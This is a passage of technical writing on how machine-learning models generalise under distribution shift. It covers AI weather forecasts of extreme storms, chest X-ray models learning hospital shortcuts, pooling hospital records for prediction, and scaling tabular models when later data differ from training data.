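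Still, the method needs only the inputs, so researchers can use it before they have any of the right answers and then collect data where the map is empty. In 2023, Li, DeCost and colleagues found that adding 1% of the test data to the training set greatly improved accuracy if they chose the examples using such a map or picked materials for which several models gave different predictions. *Transfer Learning from Homogeneous to Heterogeneous*, a 2026 study of molybdenum alloys, reports a similar benefit. The average energy error was 77 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom when the training data had no examples of the added element, and 20 when it had some.

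Other tests hold out materials based on the property being predicted rather than the elements they contain. *BOOM* (2025) does this for molecules, holding out those with unusual values of that property. It tested more than 140 combinations of model and task, and even the best model's average error was three times as large out-of-distribution as in-distribution. Forecasting a storm stronger than any on record is the same kind of problem.

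### A weather model without strong cyclones

AI weather models learn from *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The usual one, ERA5, begins for this purpose in 1979, so it contains few of the most violent storms. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested what happens when it contains none. (A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.)

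Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, which predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to forecast several days. The training data covered 1979 to 2015. In one version, they removed every moment at which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Because strong cyclones have low pressure at their centre, this removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data in total. As a control, they removed a quarter of the data at random but kept all the strong storms. Two more versions each lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin.

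They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. They counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 was below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

| Strong storms in the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| All, with a quarter of the other data removed | About the same |
| None | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
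| None in the western Pacific | Below 970 hPa for many Pacific storms |
| None in the North Atlantic | Below 970 hPa for many Atlantic storms |

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from the full model reached Category 5 strength, as did almost all of those from the control. Every forecast from the model trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. When Sun and colleagues started this model from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

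The usual tests would not have revealed the problem, because the model trained without strong storms did about as well as the other two on everyday weather, weaker cyclones and storm paths. Removing a random quarter of the data made no noticeable difference, but removing the quarter with the strong storms made Category 5 forecasts useless.

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from warm, moist air, and their strongest winds blow close to the centre. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from temperature contrasts, and very low pressure there often occurs with only light winds. The training data therefore included pressures of 970 hPa, but not in combination with the winds and other features of a tropical cyclone.

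Training on strong storms from another ocean restored part of the skill. The model without western Pacific storms forecast 3 of 13 Category 5 storms there about as well as the full model. Sun and colleagues suggest that it did worse on the rest because it had seen fewer strong storms in total. That explanation is plausible for the Pacific, which accounted for about 51% of the data removed when they excluded strong storms worldwide. It is less convincing for the Atlantic, which accounted for only about 9%. The model without Atlantic storms also fell short of the full model, so some of what a model learns about storms may be specific to an ocean.

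The experiment used one fairly old model and one kind of extreme. It also did not vary the number of weak storms, so it does not show whether several centuries of them would enable a model to predict strong ones. No record that long exists, and collecting one would take centuries.

### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), examined real records instead of removing storms from the training data. It compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A record was any temperature or wind speed beyond the most extreme value for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. The study counted each map square separately at each time, which gave 162,751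 heat records on land in 2020.

The AI models were generally more accurate than HRES over the whole year, but HRES was more accurate on heat, cold and wind records at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

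Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, think much of this result comes from how the models were compared. Developers often minimize squared error when training AI models that issue a single forecast, and such a model predicts the average of the possible outcomes when it is uncertain. HRES instead produces one possible outcome.

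A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose temperatures at some place vary around the seasonal average with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and a physical forecast equals the true temperature plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The forecast with the lowest squared error multiplies the physical forecast's departure from the average by

$$\frac{5^2}{5^2+2^2}\approx 0.86$$

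Over all days, its typical error is 1.86 degrees, slightly less than the physical forecast's 2. But on days 20 degrees above average, its predictions are 2.8 degrees too low on average and its typical error is 3.3 degrees, while the physical forecast's is still 2. The shortfall grows in proportion to how far the temperature is above average, as Zhang and colleagues found, even though this forecast has no upper limit on its predictions and no difficulty outside its training range.

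Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They also compared an AI model with HRES on the cases where both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better. Predicting the average should not be a handicap in that test, so some of the AI models' weakness may be real, although the test included far fewer cases.

To avoid the problem, Wessel and colleagues compared *ensembles*, sets of 50 or more forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. Two AI ensembles from Google predicted heat records in 2022 better than the European Centre's physical ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, but the AI ensembles still did better on scores that also penalize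 false alarms. They also did better when the forecasts were checked against weather station measurements, though by a smaller margin. When the forecasts were checked against ERA5, the ranking depended on the time of day and the score.

These results cover only one year of temperatures, and Wessel and colleagues do not rule out limits to extrapolation. *Beyond the record* (2026), which also evaluates probabilistic forecasts, likewise disputes that AI models generally fail beyond historical extremes.

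The two senses of out-of-distribution help to reconcile these findings with the cyclone experiment. A record temperature in London can be ordinary in Madrid, and a global model learns from both. Dubai's rainfall in 2024 was about twice the regional maximum in the training data, yet GraphCast and another AI model forecast it up to eight days ahead. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, reports that the researchers who studied this case attribute the forecasts to similar events elsewhere in the training data, an effect they call "translocation". In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the model trained without strong tropical cyclones had no such events to learn from.

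Newer models still underestimate the strongest cyclone winds. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found this bias in two Google models, FGN and the older GenCast, although FGN predicted the location of cyclones better than the physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. Both models learned from ERA5, in which cyclone winds are also too weak. Brief further training on more detailed data had not removed the bias. If the models inherited it from ERA5, training on more years of ERA5 would not remove it either, because the labels themselves would be wrong.

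### Supplying the missing storms

If more ordinary weather data cannot replace strong storms, one remedy is to simulate the storms. Giving rare events more weight in training helps only if the data contain some. Sun and colleagues favour using physical models to produce the missing events, which is slow because most simulations never produce an extreme. A fast AI model can speed this up by estimating which simulations are likely to produce one, so that computing time can go to those. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) applies this idea to a climate model. An article on a University of Chicago website reports that such a combination succeeded in early tests at estimating the probabilities of extreme heatwaves.

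Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start from real storms instead. They use a weather model to calculate how each small change in the starting conditions alters the outcome, then adjust those conditions step by step until the simulated storm behaves as they want. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. With small changes to the starting conditions, the simulated storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and reached a central pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as synthetic training data.

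AI models that generate storms might also help, though in 2025 Sun and colleagues knew of none that had produced realistic extremes beyond its own training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) tests this with a rainfall model called StormGen. Its developers removed the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data and had StormGen generate 32 versions of each. This is easier than forecasting because they gave StormGen each removed storm's initial rainfall and told it to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict that a storm will become extreme.

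## Hospital records: adding patients from other hospitals

A pneumonia detector can do well on new X-rays from the hospital that supplied its training data but worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using about 158,000 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and Indiana University's network. They trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana images only for testing.

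The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
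| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined patients, but at each hospital separately it did about as well as the network trained only on that hospital's patients. The combined score was high because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai. There, 34% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% at NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, scores 0.861.

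Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image, and its style differs between hospitals, but the network could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates harmed prediction, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of the total. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on patients from both hospitals combined and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it was 0.899 on the combined patients and 0.641 in Indiana. Both training sets had the same number of images and the same number of cases.

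In the first experiment, the network trained on data from both hospitals had the highest AUC at Indiana, so these results do not show that a model trained on one hospital's data would have done better there. All the Indiana figures are uncertain, however, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

### How a scanner mark becomes a shortcut

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays. At A, 400 of the patients are ill, compared with only 50 at B. At both hospitals, a particular shadow appears on 80% of ill patients' X-rays and 20% of healthy patients'.

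In the data from A, 320 of the 440 patients with the shadow are ill (73%), so a model trained on A alone predicts "ill" whenever the shadow is present. This rule is right for 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy patients at either hospital.

Adding B's images to the training set brings in 230 patients with the shadow, but only 40 of them (17%) are ill. If nothing in the images identified the hospital, the model would keep its rule, because 54% of all patients with the shadow are ill. But if B's scanner leaves a recognizable mark, the model can do better on average by predicting "healthy" for every image with that mark.

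| Group | Patients | Accuracy after training on A | Accuracy after training on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, hospital A | 400 | 80% | 80% |
| Healthy, hospital A | 600 | 80% | 80% |
| Ill, hospital B | 50 | 80% | 0% |
| Healthy, hospital B | 950 | 80% | 100% |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 80% | 87.5% |

Overall accuracy rises, but *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy for any group, falls from 80% to zero. The model would also miss every ill patient at a third hospital that used B's type of scanner, even if illness were as common there as at A.

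Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured how often this happens with real X-rays. They used four public collections of between 100,000 and 243,000 images, each from a different hospital source, and nine labels such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. For each label and each ordered pair of hospitals, they trained one network on the first hospital and another on both. They tested both networks on four groups, the patients with and without the condition at each hospital.

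Adding images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases, or 43%, although half of the test groups came from that hospital. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of images fixed, accuracy fell in 51% of cases, so some of the benefit of a second hospital comes from having more images.

In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from their hospital and fell for the others, as in the example. The harm also tended to be greater when the condition was rarer at the added hospital. Networks trained only to detect disease still encoded enough about an image's source to distinguish any two of the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from their training data.

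Worst-group accuracy can exaggerate the damage because it depends on the cut-off for classifying a patient as ill. In the example, the combined model still predicts a 17% chance of illness for B's patients with the shadow and about 1% for those without it. With a lower cut-off for B, the model would again identify 40 of its 50 ill patients. Zech and colleagues' table is consistent with this, since adding a second hospital hardly changed the AUC within either one. In their experiment with unequal rates, however, the AUC fell in Indiana. The AUC does not depend on a cut-off, so this suggests that the model's ranking of patients can get worse too.

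### Rebalancing and hiding the hospital

One remedy is to discard healthy patients from the hospital where illness is rarer until the rates match. In the example, this means keeping only 75 of B's 950 healthy patients. The mark then no longer helps predict illness, and accuracy returns to 80% in every group, but B contributes 125 images instead of 1,000.

Compton and colleagues tried rebalancing in all 108 cases. In 47 of them, adding the second hospital's data had done harm. Rebalancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of those 47, but in only 33 of the 45 did it also beat training on the first hospital's data alone. In the other 61 cases, where the second hospital's data had helped, rebalancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 26, probably because it discarded useful images. They did not test giving the rarer cases more weight, which would keep every image.

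Another remedy is to train a network so that its internal features contain less information about the hospital, though this can also remove information about disease when the two are correlated. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* (Bouaziz and Chebouba, 2026) tested this approach on two of the same X-ray collections. A simple classifier could identify an image's source from the network's features 99% of the time without this training and 85% of the time with it, compared with 50% for guessing. On a third collection, the average AUC for pneumonia was 0.78 without the training and 0.72 with it, and the results with it varied widely between three runs.

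These marks still appear in the features that large pretrained models compute. *CRUX* (2026), a lung-cancer study, used a pretrained model called UNI to compute features from tissue images, and those features formed a distinct cluster for each hospital.

### The data addition dilemma

A hospital that has used all its own records for training can get more only from other hospitals. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied whether to add such records. This decision involves the same trade-off between variance and bias that De Silva and colleagues found when they mixed two sources.

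Shen and colleagues used the 12 hospitals with the most patients in eICU, a database of about 200,000 intensive-care stays at 208 American hospitals. They trained models to predict whether a patient would die, using data from the first 24 hours of the stay. They trained on 1,500 stays from one hospital, added 1,500 from another to the training data, and tested on 400 other stays from the first hospital.

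The effect of adding patients depended on which hospitals were paired. With logistic regression, a simple model that sums weighted features, adding patients from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. At most of the hospitals, 5% to 10% of patients died, so 400 test patients include only about 20 to 40 deaths, too few for the 0.01 drop to mean much.

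The loss was clearer with census data. Shen and colleagues trained five kinds of model to predict income level in South Dakota, first on 4,000 people from that state and then with 12,000 Californians added. Accuracy fell by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for every model except XGBoost, and accuracy for the worst-served racial group fell by similar amounts.

They also enlarged a training set while keeping it three quarters Californian. The model's accuracy in South Dakota rose steadily as the set grew from 4,000 people to 16,000, but it stayed below the best result from the first experiment. This learning curve alone would correctly show that adding more of the mixture helped, but not that a smaller local sample was better.

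### Choosing which hospital to add

Shen and colleagues looked for a measure that would identify good partners in advance. Differences between hospitals in age, sex, race and death rates did not significantly predict how well a model from one would work at another. Their best measure used a classifier trained to tell two hospitals' patients apart, much like the one Ben-David and colleagues used for product reviews. If s(x) is the classifier's estimate of the chance that patient x comes from hospital P rather than Q, the score is its average over P's patients:

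$$\text{Score}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,[\,s(x)\,]$$

A score of about 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the hospitals apart, and a score near 1 means the hospitals are very different. Scores based on 100 patients had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on 2,000, so a hospital could request a small sample before negotiating for the rest.

However, it only weakly predicts how AUC changes when a model trained at one hospital is used at another. The correlation was −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Shen and colleagues then used the measure to choose which three hospitals' data to add at each of two hospitals. At hospital 199, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.842 with local data alone, 0.855 after adding the three most similar hospitals, and 0.826 after adding the three least similar. The most similar hospitals also worked best at hospital 443. But worst-group accuracy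 rose from 58% to 83% at hospital 443 and fell from 75% to 50% at hospital 199, probably because some groups had very few patients.

Fuentes, Xu and Chen (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination*, tested the score at all 12 hospitals, using encryption so that no hospital had to reveal its records. They added the one, two or three most similar partners to each hospital's data, and the AUC rose in 34 of the 36 cases. But the score correlated only weakly with the gain from adding a single partner (−0.18, which explains about 3% of the variation). With three partners, the median gain was 0.020, against 0.008 to 0.014 for partners chosen by race, sex or age. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from having more patients, which is unsurprising for a hospital that starts with 1,500.

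The score was no better at predicting changes in accuracy for individual groups of patients. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026), a follow-up on the same hospitals, found no significant relation between the similarity of an added hospital and the change in accuracy for Black or white patients. Adding more patients from a group did not reliably improve accuracy for that group either. The choice of hospital still mattered a great deal. For Black patients, the best addition raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average and the worst lowered it by 4.1.

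Tan and colleagues found a better predictor in the gap between the share of a group for whom the model predicts the outcome and the share who actually have it. Added data that narrowed this gap tended to raise accuracy. This relation is partly arithmetic, because if a model predicts death for 5% of a group and 9% die, at least 4% of its predictions must be wrong. Measuring the gap also requires training a model with the new data and testing it on local patients whose outcomes are known, and a hospital that can do that could measure accuracy directly.

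They also tried *calibration*, which adjusts a model's predicted probabilities to match the outcomes of held-out patients. With the best choice of hospital, calibration increased the gain for white patients and those recorded as "other", but not for Black patients. With the worst choice, it increased the loss for Black patients and those recorded as "other". The loss for "other" reached 13 points.

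### When pooling many hospitals helps

The strongest recent evidence for pooling comes from *Exploring the limits of localization* (Cao, Balczewski and colleagues, 2026), a study that used about 44,000 training cases from 23 American hospitals to predict kidney injury after heart surgery. On later patients, the pooled model had an AUC of 0.856 for any kidney injury, compared with 0.770 for models trained at single hospitals. No hospital did best with its own model. Small hospitals gained most, and five had too few cases to train their own. Pooling four hospitals gave about half of the total improvement.

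Pooling had several advantages here that it lacked in the pneumonia experiments. The hospitals averaged only about 1,900 training cases each, so a larger sample could help a lot. Their outcome rates were also similar, with 24% to 34% of patients developing kidney injury in the middle half of hospitals, so recognizing the hospital would do little to help a model predict a patient's outcome. The most informative variable was blood creatinine, which presumably means much the same everywhere.

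Pooling data from several hospitals can also work better than results from the individual hospitals suggest. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, used the same eICU database as Shen and colleagues, but trained one model across many of its hospitals. The model transferred well to separate hospitals, even compared with a model retrained on those hospitals' own data. In a smaller Dutch study, *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, a model trained on two hospitals matched each hospital's own model and lost slightly less accuracy at a third hospital than either single-hospital model did.

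Adding patients from other hospitals helps less when a hospital already has plenty of its own. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) turned about 122,000 intensive-care stays from three large health systems into sequences of events, such as blood tests and transfers between wards. They trained a model to predict the next event, as a language model predicts the next word, then used its internal features in simple classifiers to predict 12 outcomes. Training on all three systems raised the average AUC only from 0.810 to 0.816. Multi-site training helped most where local data were scarce, and local models became competitive after about 3,000 examples.

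Models pretrained this way did lose less performance when used in another health system. When Burkhart and colleagues used a model from another health system, the average AUC fell by 0.025, compared with 0.079 for a standard method based on decision trees. The three health systems in the study had already converted their records to a common format, and experts had matched the local codes for tests and measurements.

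A model's representation of patient records seems to matter in the same way as its representation of chemical elements. In *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026), a model with hand-built features did best when trained separately at each site, while models that used the text of the records benefited more reliably from pooling data across sites. Two hospitals may use different codes for the same test, but written descriptions can show that the tests are related.

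Even records from another country can help when the two countries' codes are matched. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) compared training sets of equal total length for predicting illness in American patients. Adding records from Taiwan's national health insurance worked better than repeating records from a single American source, particularly when American data were limited.

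However, pretraining on one health system does not always beat a simple local method. *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model* (Nicora, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used features from a model pretrained on Stanford patients to predict how long patients would stay at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. In rehabilitation, the best R² was 0.33 with these features and 0.36 with plain counts of the codes in each patient's record. In oncology, the figures were 0.16 and 0.17. The Stanford model's vocabulary covered 98% of the Italian diagnosis codes but only 36% of the drug codes.

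## Large data tables whose future differs from their past

Banks, airlines and delivery companies often have millions of rows of past data, but they want predictions for next month or next year. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, October 2026) measured how much extra rows help. On most of its eight tasks, going from 10,000 rows to around ten million improved predictions on test sets that differed from the training data and mostly came from a later period. Beyond about a million rows, however, the benefit depended on which data the researchers used to choose the model. On three tasks, the wrong choice of data meant that extra rows made predictions for the later period worse.

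### Eight tasks with up to ten million rows

In the flight task, each row describes a scheduled flight, and the model predicts whether it will leave more than 15 minutes late. The training flights date from 2016 to 2022 and the test flights from 2024. The test data also come from a later period in six other tasks, which cover weather, delivery times, cooking times, map routing, bank fraud and responses in a financial market. In the eighth task, the model rates how relevant a document is to a search query, and the test queries come from a different distribution than the training queries. Four of the tables are larger versions of tables in *TabReD* (2024), a collection of industrial tables whose test data come from a later period.

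Rubachev and colleagues kept each test fixed and repeatedly doubled the training set by adding new rows. They also held back rows from the training period as in-distribution controls. The table shows their results on the shifted tests for TabPack, an ensemble of neural networks that was among the most accurate methods. For flight delays and fraud, the measure is average precision, which is 1 if a model ranks every late flight or fraud above all other rows. About 0.5% of the rows in the fraud test were fraudulent, so a random ranking would score about 0.005.

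| Task | Measure | 10,000 rows | 1.28 million rows | Largest training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search relevance | Error | 0.1570 | 0.1316 | 0.1191 |
| Weather | Error | 1.5934 | 1.4090 | 1.3852 |
| Map routing | Error | 0.1655 | 0.1585 | 0.1574 |
| Delivery time | Error | 0.5596 | 0.5432 | 0.5407 |
| Cooking time | Error | 0.4862 | 0.4771 | 0.4753 |
| Market response | Error | 0.8089 | 0.8056 | 0.8056 |
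| Flight delay | Average precision | 0.3522 | 0.3697 | 0.3739 |
| Bank fraud | Average precision | 0.0317 | 0.0800 | 0.0871 |

The extra rows cut the error by 24% for search relevance and 13% for weather, but by only 2% for cooking times and 0.4% for market responses. Rubachev and colleagues fitted learning curves with an error floor. On seven of the eight tasks, a single exponent for all methods worked almost as well as a separate one for each. Better methods therefore lowered the curve without making it steeper, as Hestness and colleagues had found in other fields. The exponent is a poor guide to the size of the gain. It was highest for market responses, where each doubling of the rows removed about a fifth of the error above the floor, but the floor made up nearly all of the error.

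These results depend on how the researchers chose each model's settings. For flights, they used validation data from 2023, which falls between the training and test periods. Data from in between usually resemble the test data more closely than the training data do.

### Choosing a model with data from the training period

Developers of a neural network have to choose its size, how fast it learns and when to stop training. They usually try many combinations and keep the one with the lowest error on the validation set. Rubachev and colleagues repeated this process with validation rows from the training period, but kept the training rows and the number of trials the same.

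With small training sets, choosing models with later rows instead of training-period rows usually made little difference on the shifted tests, but it began to matter at about a million rows. For weather, flight delays and cooking times, networks chosen with training-period rows kept improving on the training period as the training set grew, but got worse on the later period. Networks chosen with later rows generally held steady or improved on the later period, though sometimes with a higher error on the training period. LightGBM, which combines decision trees, was less sensitive to this choice. When its settings were chosen with training-period rows, it mostly gained less from extra data or got slightly worse.

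The rent model can illustrate how this happens. Suppose that in 2019 each street had its own premium or discount, with a standard deviation of £50, and that other differences between similar flats had a standard deviation of £200. The website can ignore streets, or it can estimate each street's premium by averaging the m records it has from that street. By 2026, the premiums vary as much as before but have a correlation of only 0.25 with the old ones. Leaving aside the general rise in rents, the typical error from street premiums is £50 in either year if the model ignores streets. If it uses the estimated premiums, the error is

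$$\text{2019: }\frac{200}{\sqrt m}\qquad\qquad \text{2026: }\sqrt{2(1-0.25)\times 50^2+\frac{200^2}{m}}$$

| Records per street | Error ignoring streets, either year | Error using premiums, 2019 | Error using premiums, 2026 | Better model on 2019 flats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £50 | £100 | £117 | Ignores streets |
| 64 | £50 | £25 | £66 | Uses premiums |
| 1,024 | £50 | £6 | £62 | Uses premiums |

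Once there are more than 16 records per street, the model with premiums does better on 2019 flats. A website that chooses its model by testing on 2019 flats will switch to it, and the 2026 error will rise from £50 to £66 by the time there are 64 records per street. If the website tested on 2026 flats instead, it would keep the simpler model however many records it had. It might also find that counting only a quarter of each old premium lowers the 2026 error to about £48 when there are plenty of records. A real table probably contains many such patterns that become worth learning at different table sizes, so the error could rise gradually.

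Rubachev and colleagues trained 95,700 networks to find out how the best network size depends on the amount of data. For each task and training size, they trained 1,100 networks, covering 11 widths and 100 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty. They checked each network 100 times during training, which gave about 110,000 versions to choose from. With that many candidates, the version that scores best can easily differ between two validation sets, even though all the versions were trained on the same rows.

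On the in-distribution tests, larger networks did better on almost all the tasks, and their advantage grew with the training set. On the shifted tests, networks with about 100,000 adjustable numbers were large enough for most tasks, although the largest tested had about ten million. Choosing networks by in-distribution validation therefore leads to ever larger ones as the training set grows, with little or no consistent benefit on the target. But size alone may not explain the harm. In the sweep of shifted tests, Rubachev and colleagues still used target-like validation rows to choose each network's learning rate, weight penalty and stopping point, which may have kept the large networks from doing worse.

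Sanyal and colleagues had produced the same divergence in a simulation by combining wrong labels with irrelevant features. The tabular study also found it in real tables as the number of examples grew, but did not test whether wrong labels caused it. In the rent example, every label is correct. The tabular study covered only eight tasks, and the clearest reversals occurred on three of them. Each test covered a single later period, such as July for weather, so another period might have given a different result.

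### Whether to train on the newest rows or choose with them

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these findings. The validation set for the TabReD tables is usually the most recent rows before the test period. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) instead chose validation rows at random from the whole period before the test. Test accuracy improved by an average of 2.17% across eleven methods.

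The improvement came largely from the training data. When the newest rows serve as the validation set, the model never trains on them, although they are probably the most like the target. Cai and Ye measured the effects of the training and validation data separately, using three of the methods. Training on newer rows improved results by 1.62% when the validation set stayed the same. With the training rows unchanged, results improved by 0.59% when the time gap between training and validation data was closer to the gap between training and test data. This second result agrees with the 2026 study, which also kept the training rows fixed.

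Random validation rows also made results less consistent, raising the standard deviation between runs by 154% on average. Cai and Ye instead trained on the newest rows and validated on the oldest, assuming that a model that works some months before its training period will work about as many months after it. This split gave the same average improvement as random rows but raised the standard deviation by only 17%. The method depends on the data changing at a roughly constant rate, which would not hold if, for example, a pandemic began just before the test.

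A company with one recent month of labelled data could also use it to choose the settings and then add it to the training set for a final model. Rubachev and colleagues suggest this kind of retraining for neural networks but did not test it.

Validation data from outside the training distribution are useful only if they resemble the target. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of real distribution shifts, found that choosing models with out-of-distribution validation data gave results on the target comparable to or better than choosing with in-distribution data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found the opposite. *WILDS* suggests that this may be because the datasets in that study had only a few sources, which could be as different as cartoons and photographs. A model that does well on cartoons is not necessarily the best for photographs.

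### Pretrained table models

Some newer models do not need training for each task. Their developers train them in advance on millions of tables, which are often artificial. To use one, an analyst gives it the labelled training rows, called the context, together with the new rows, and it fills in the missing answers. Rubachev and colleagues tested several of these models with up to 640,000 rows of context. With the full context, TabPFN v3.5 did better on all eight shifted tests than it had with 10,000 rows, but some other models got worse on some tasks:

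| Model | Task and measure | 10,000 rows | 80,000 rows | 640,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v3.5 | Cooking time, error | 0.4909 | 0.4866 | 0.4842 |
| Kumo large | Cooking time, error | 0.4850 | 0.4825 | 0.4852 |
| Kumo large | Flight delay, average precision | 0.3555 | 0.3627 | 0.3669 |
| Kumo medium | Flight delay, average precision | 0.3582 | 0.3632 | 0.3513 |

The larger Kumo model kept improving on flight delays while the medium one got worse, but on cooking times the larger model ended up with the higher error. Rubachev and colleagues do not determine why the models differ.

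These models have no separate validation step, so analysts commonly add any target-like rows to the context. To compare this with using such rows to choose a neural network, Rubachev and colleagues made the shifts larger by restricting the training data:

| Task | Training rows | Target-like rows | Test rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Late spring 2023 | June 2023 | July 2023 |
| Flight delay | March to December 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
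| Cooking time | Earliest quarter of the training rows | 21 to 27 December 2023 | From 28 December 2023 |

The weather data are recent but cover only a small part of the year, and adding more rows from late spring would not fill in the other seasons. The flight data come from the first year of the pandemic and leave out 2021 and 2022.

When the training set was small, adding between 5,000 and 40,000 target-like rows to TabPFN v3.5's context improved its predictions considerably, and larger additions helped more. But as Rubachev and colleagues added more of the restricted training rows, its predictions began to get worse on all three tasks. The neural network was generally more stable and improved as the training set grew. It did about as well with 5,000 validation rows as with 40,000.

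Dilution may explain part of TabPFN's decline. If a context contains 5,000 target-like rows and 10,000 others, the target-like rows make up a third of it, but with 500,000 others they make up only about 1%, and nothing marks which rows are useful. De Silva and colleagues found a similar rise in error when they mixed images from two sources without marking which source each image came from. For the neural network, the extra spring rows may have helped it learn patterns more accurately that also hold in summer, while the June rows helped to select a version that relied on those patterns.

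The two methods in this comparison used different kinds of model, and the network never trained on the target-like rows, so the comparison does not show that those rows are best used for choosing a model. Rubachev and colleagues propose giving pretrained models a way to treat these rows differently from the rest of the context.

Using only the training rows most similar to each new case would shorten the context but might not solve the problem. *TabDivER* (2026) notes that under concept shift, similar rows can have outdated labels. For example, the closest match for a newly listed flat may be an old listing on the same street, with a rent that is out of date.

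### Earlier tests of shift in tables

An earlier test was more reassuring. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting diabetes or whether a loan will be repaid. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy had a correlation of 0.81, similar to the linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found for images. No method eliminated the drop in accuracy under shift, and methods designed for robustness tended to reduce it only by lowering in-distribution accuracy. The drop was larger when the proportion of yes answers changed more between training and test.

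Gardner and colleagues found a correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and concluded that improving the first would probably improve the second. But they calculated the correlation across all tasks and methods together, so it partly reflects differences in how easy the tasks are, both with and without a shift. They also used in-distribution validation data to choose every model and did not vary the number of training rows within a task. They therefore could not have detected a divergence between the two accuracies that appears only as a table grows.

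Pretrained models follow much the same pattern. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on three of these tasks and reported AUC losses of 0.003 to 0.060. Models with higher in-distribution scores tended to score higher under shift too, but none was consistently more robust than its in-distribution score would suggest. This study did not vary the number of rows either.

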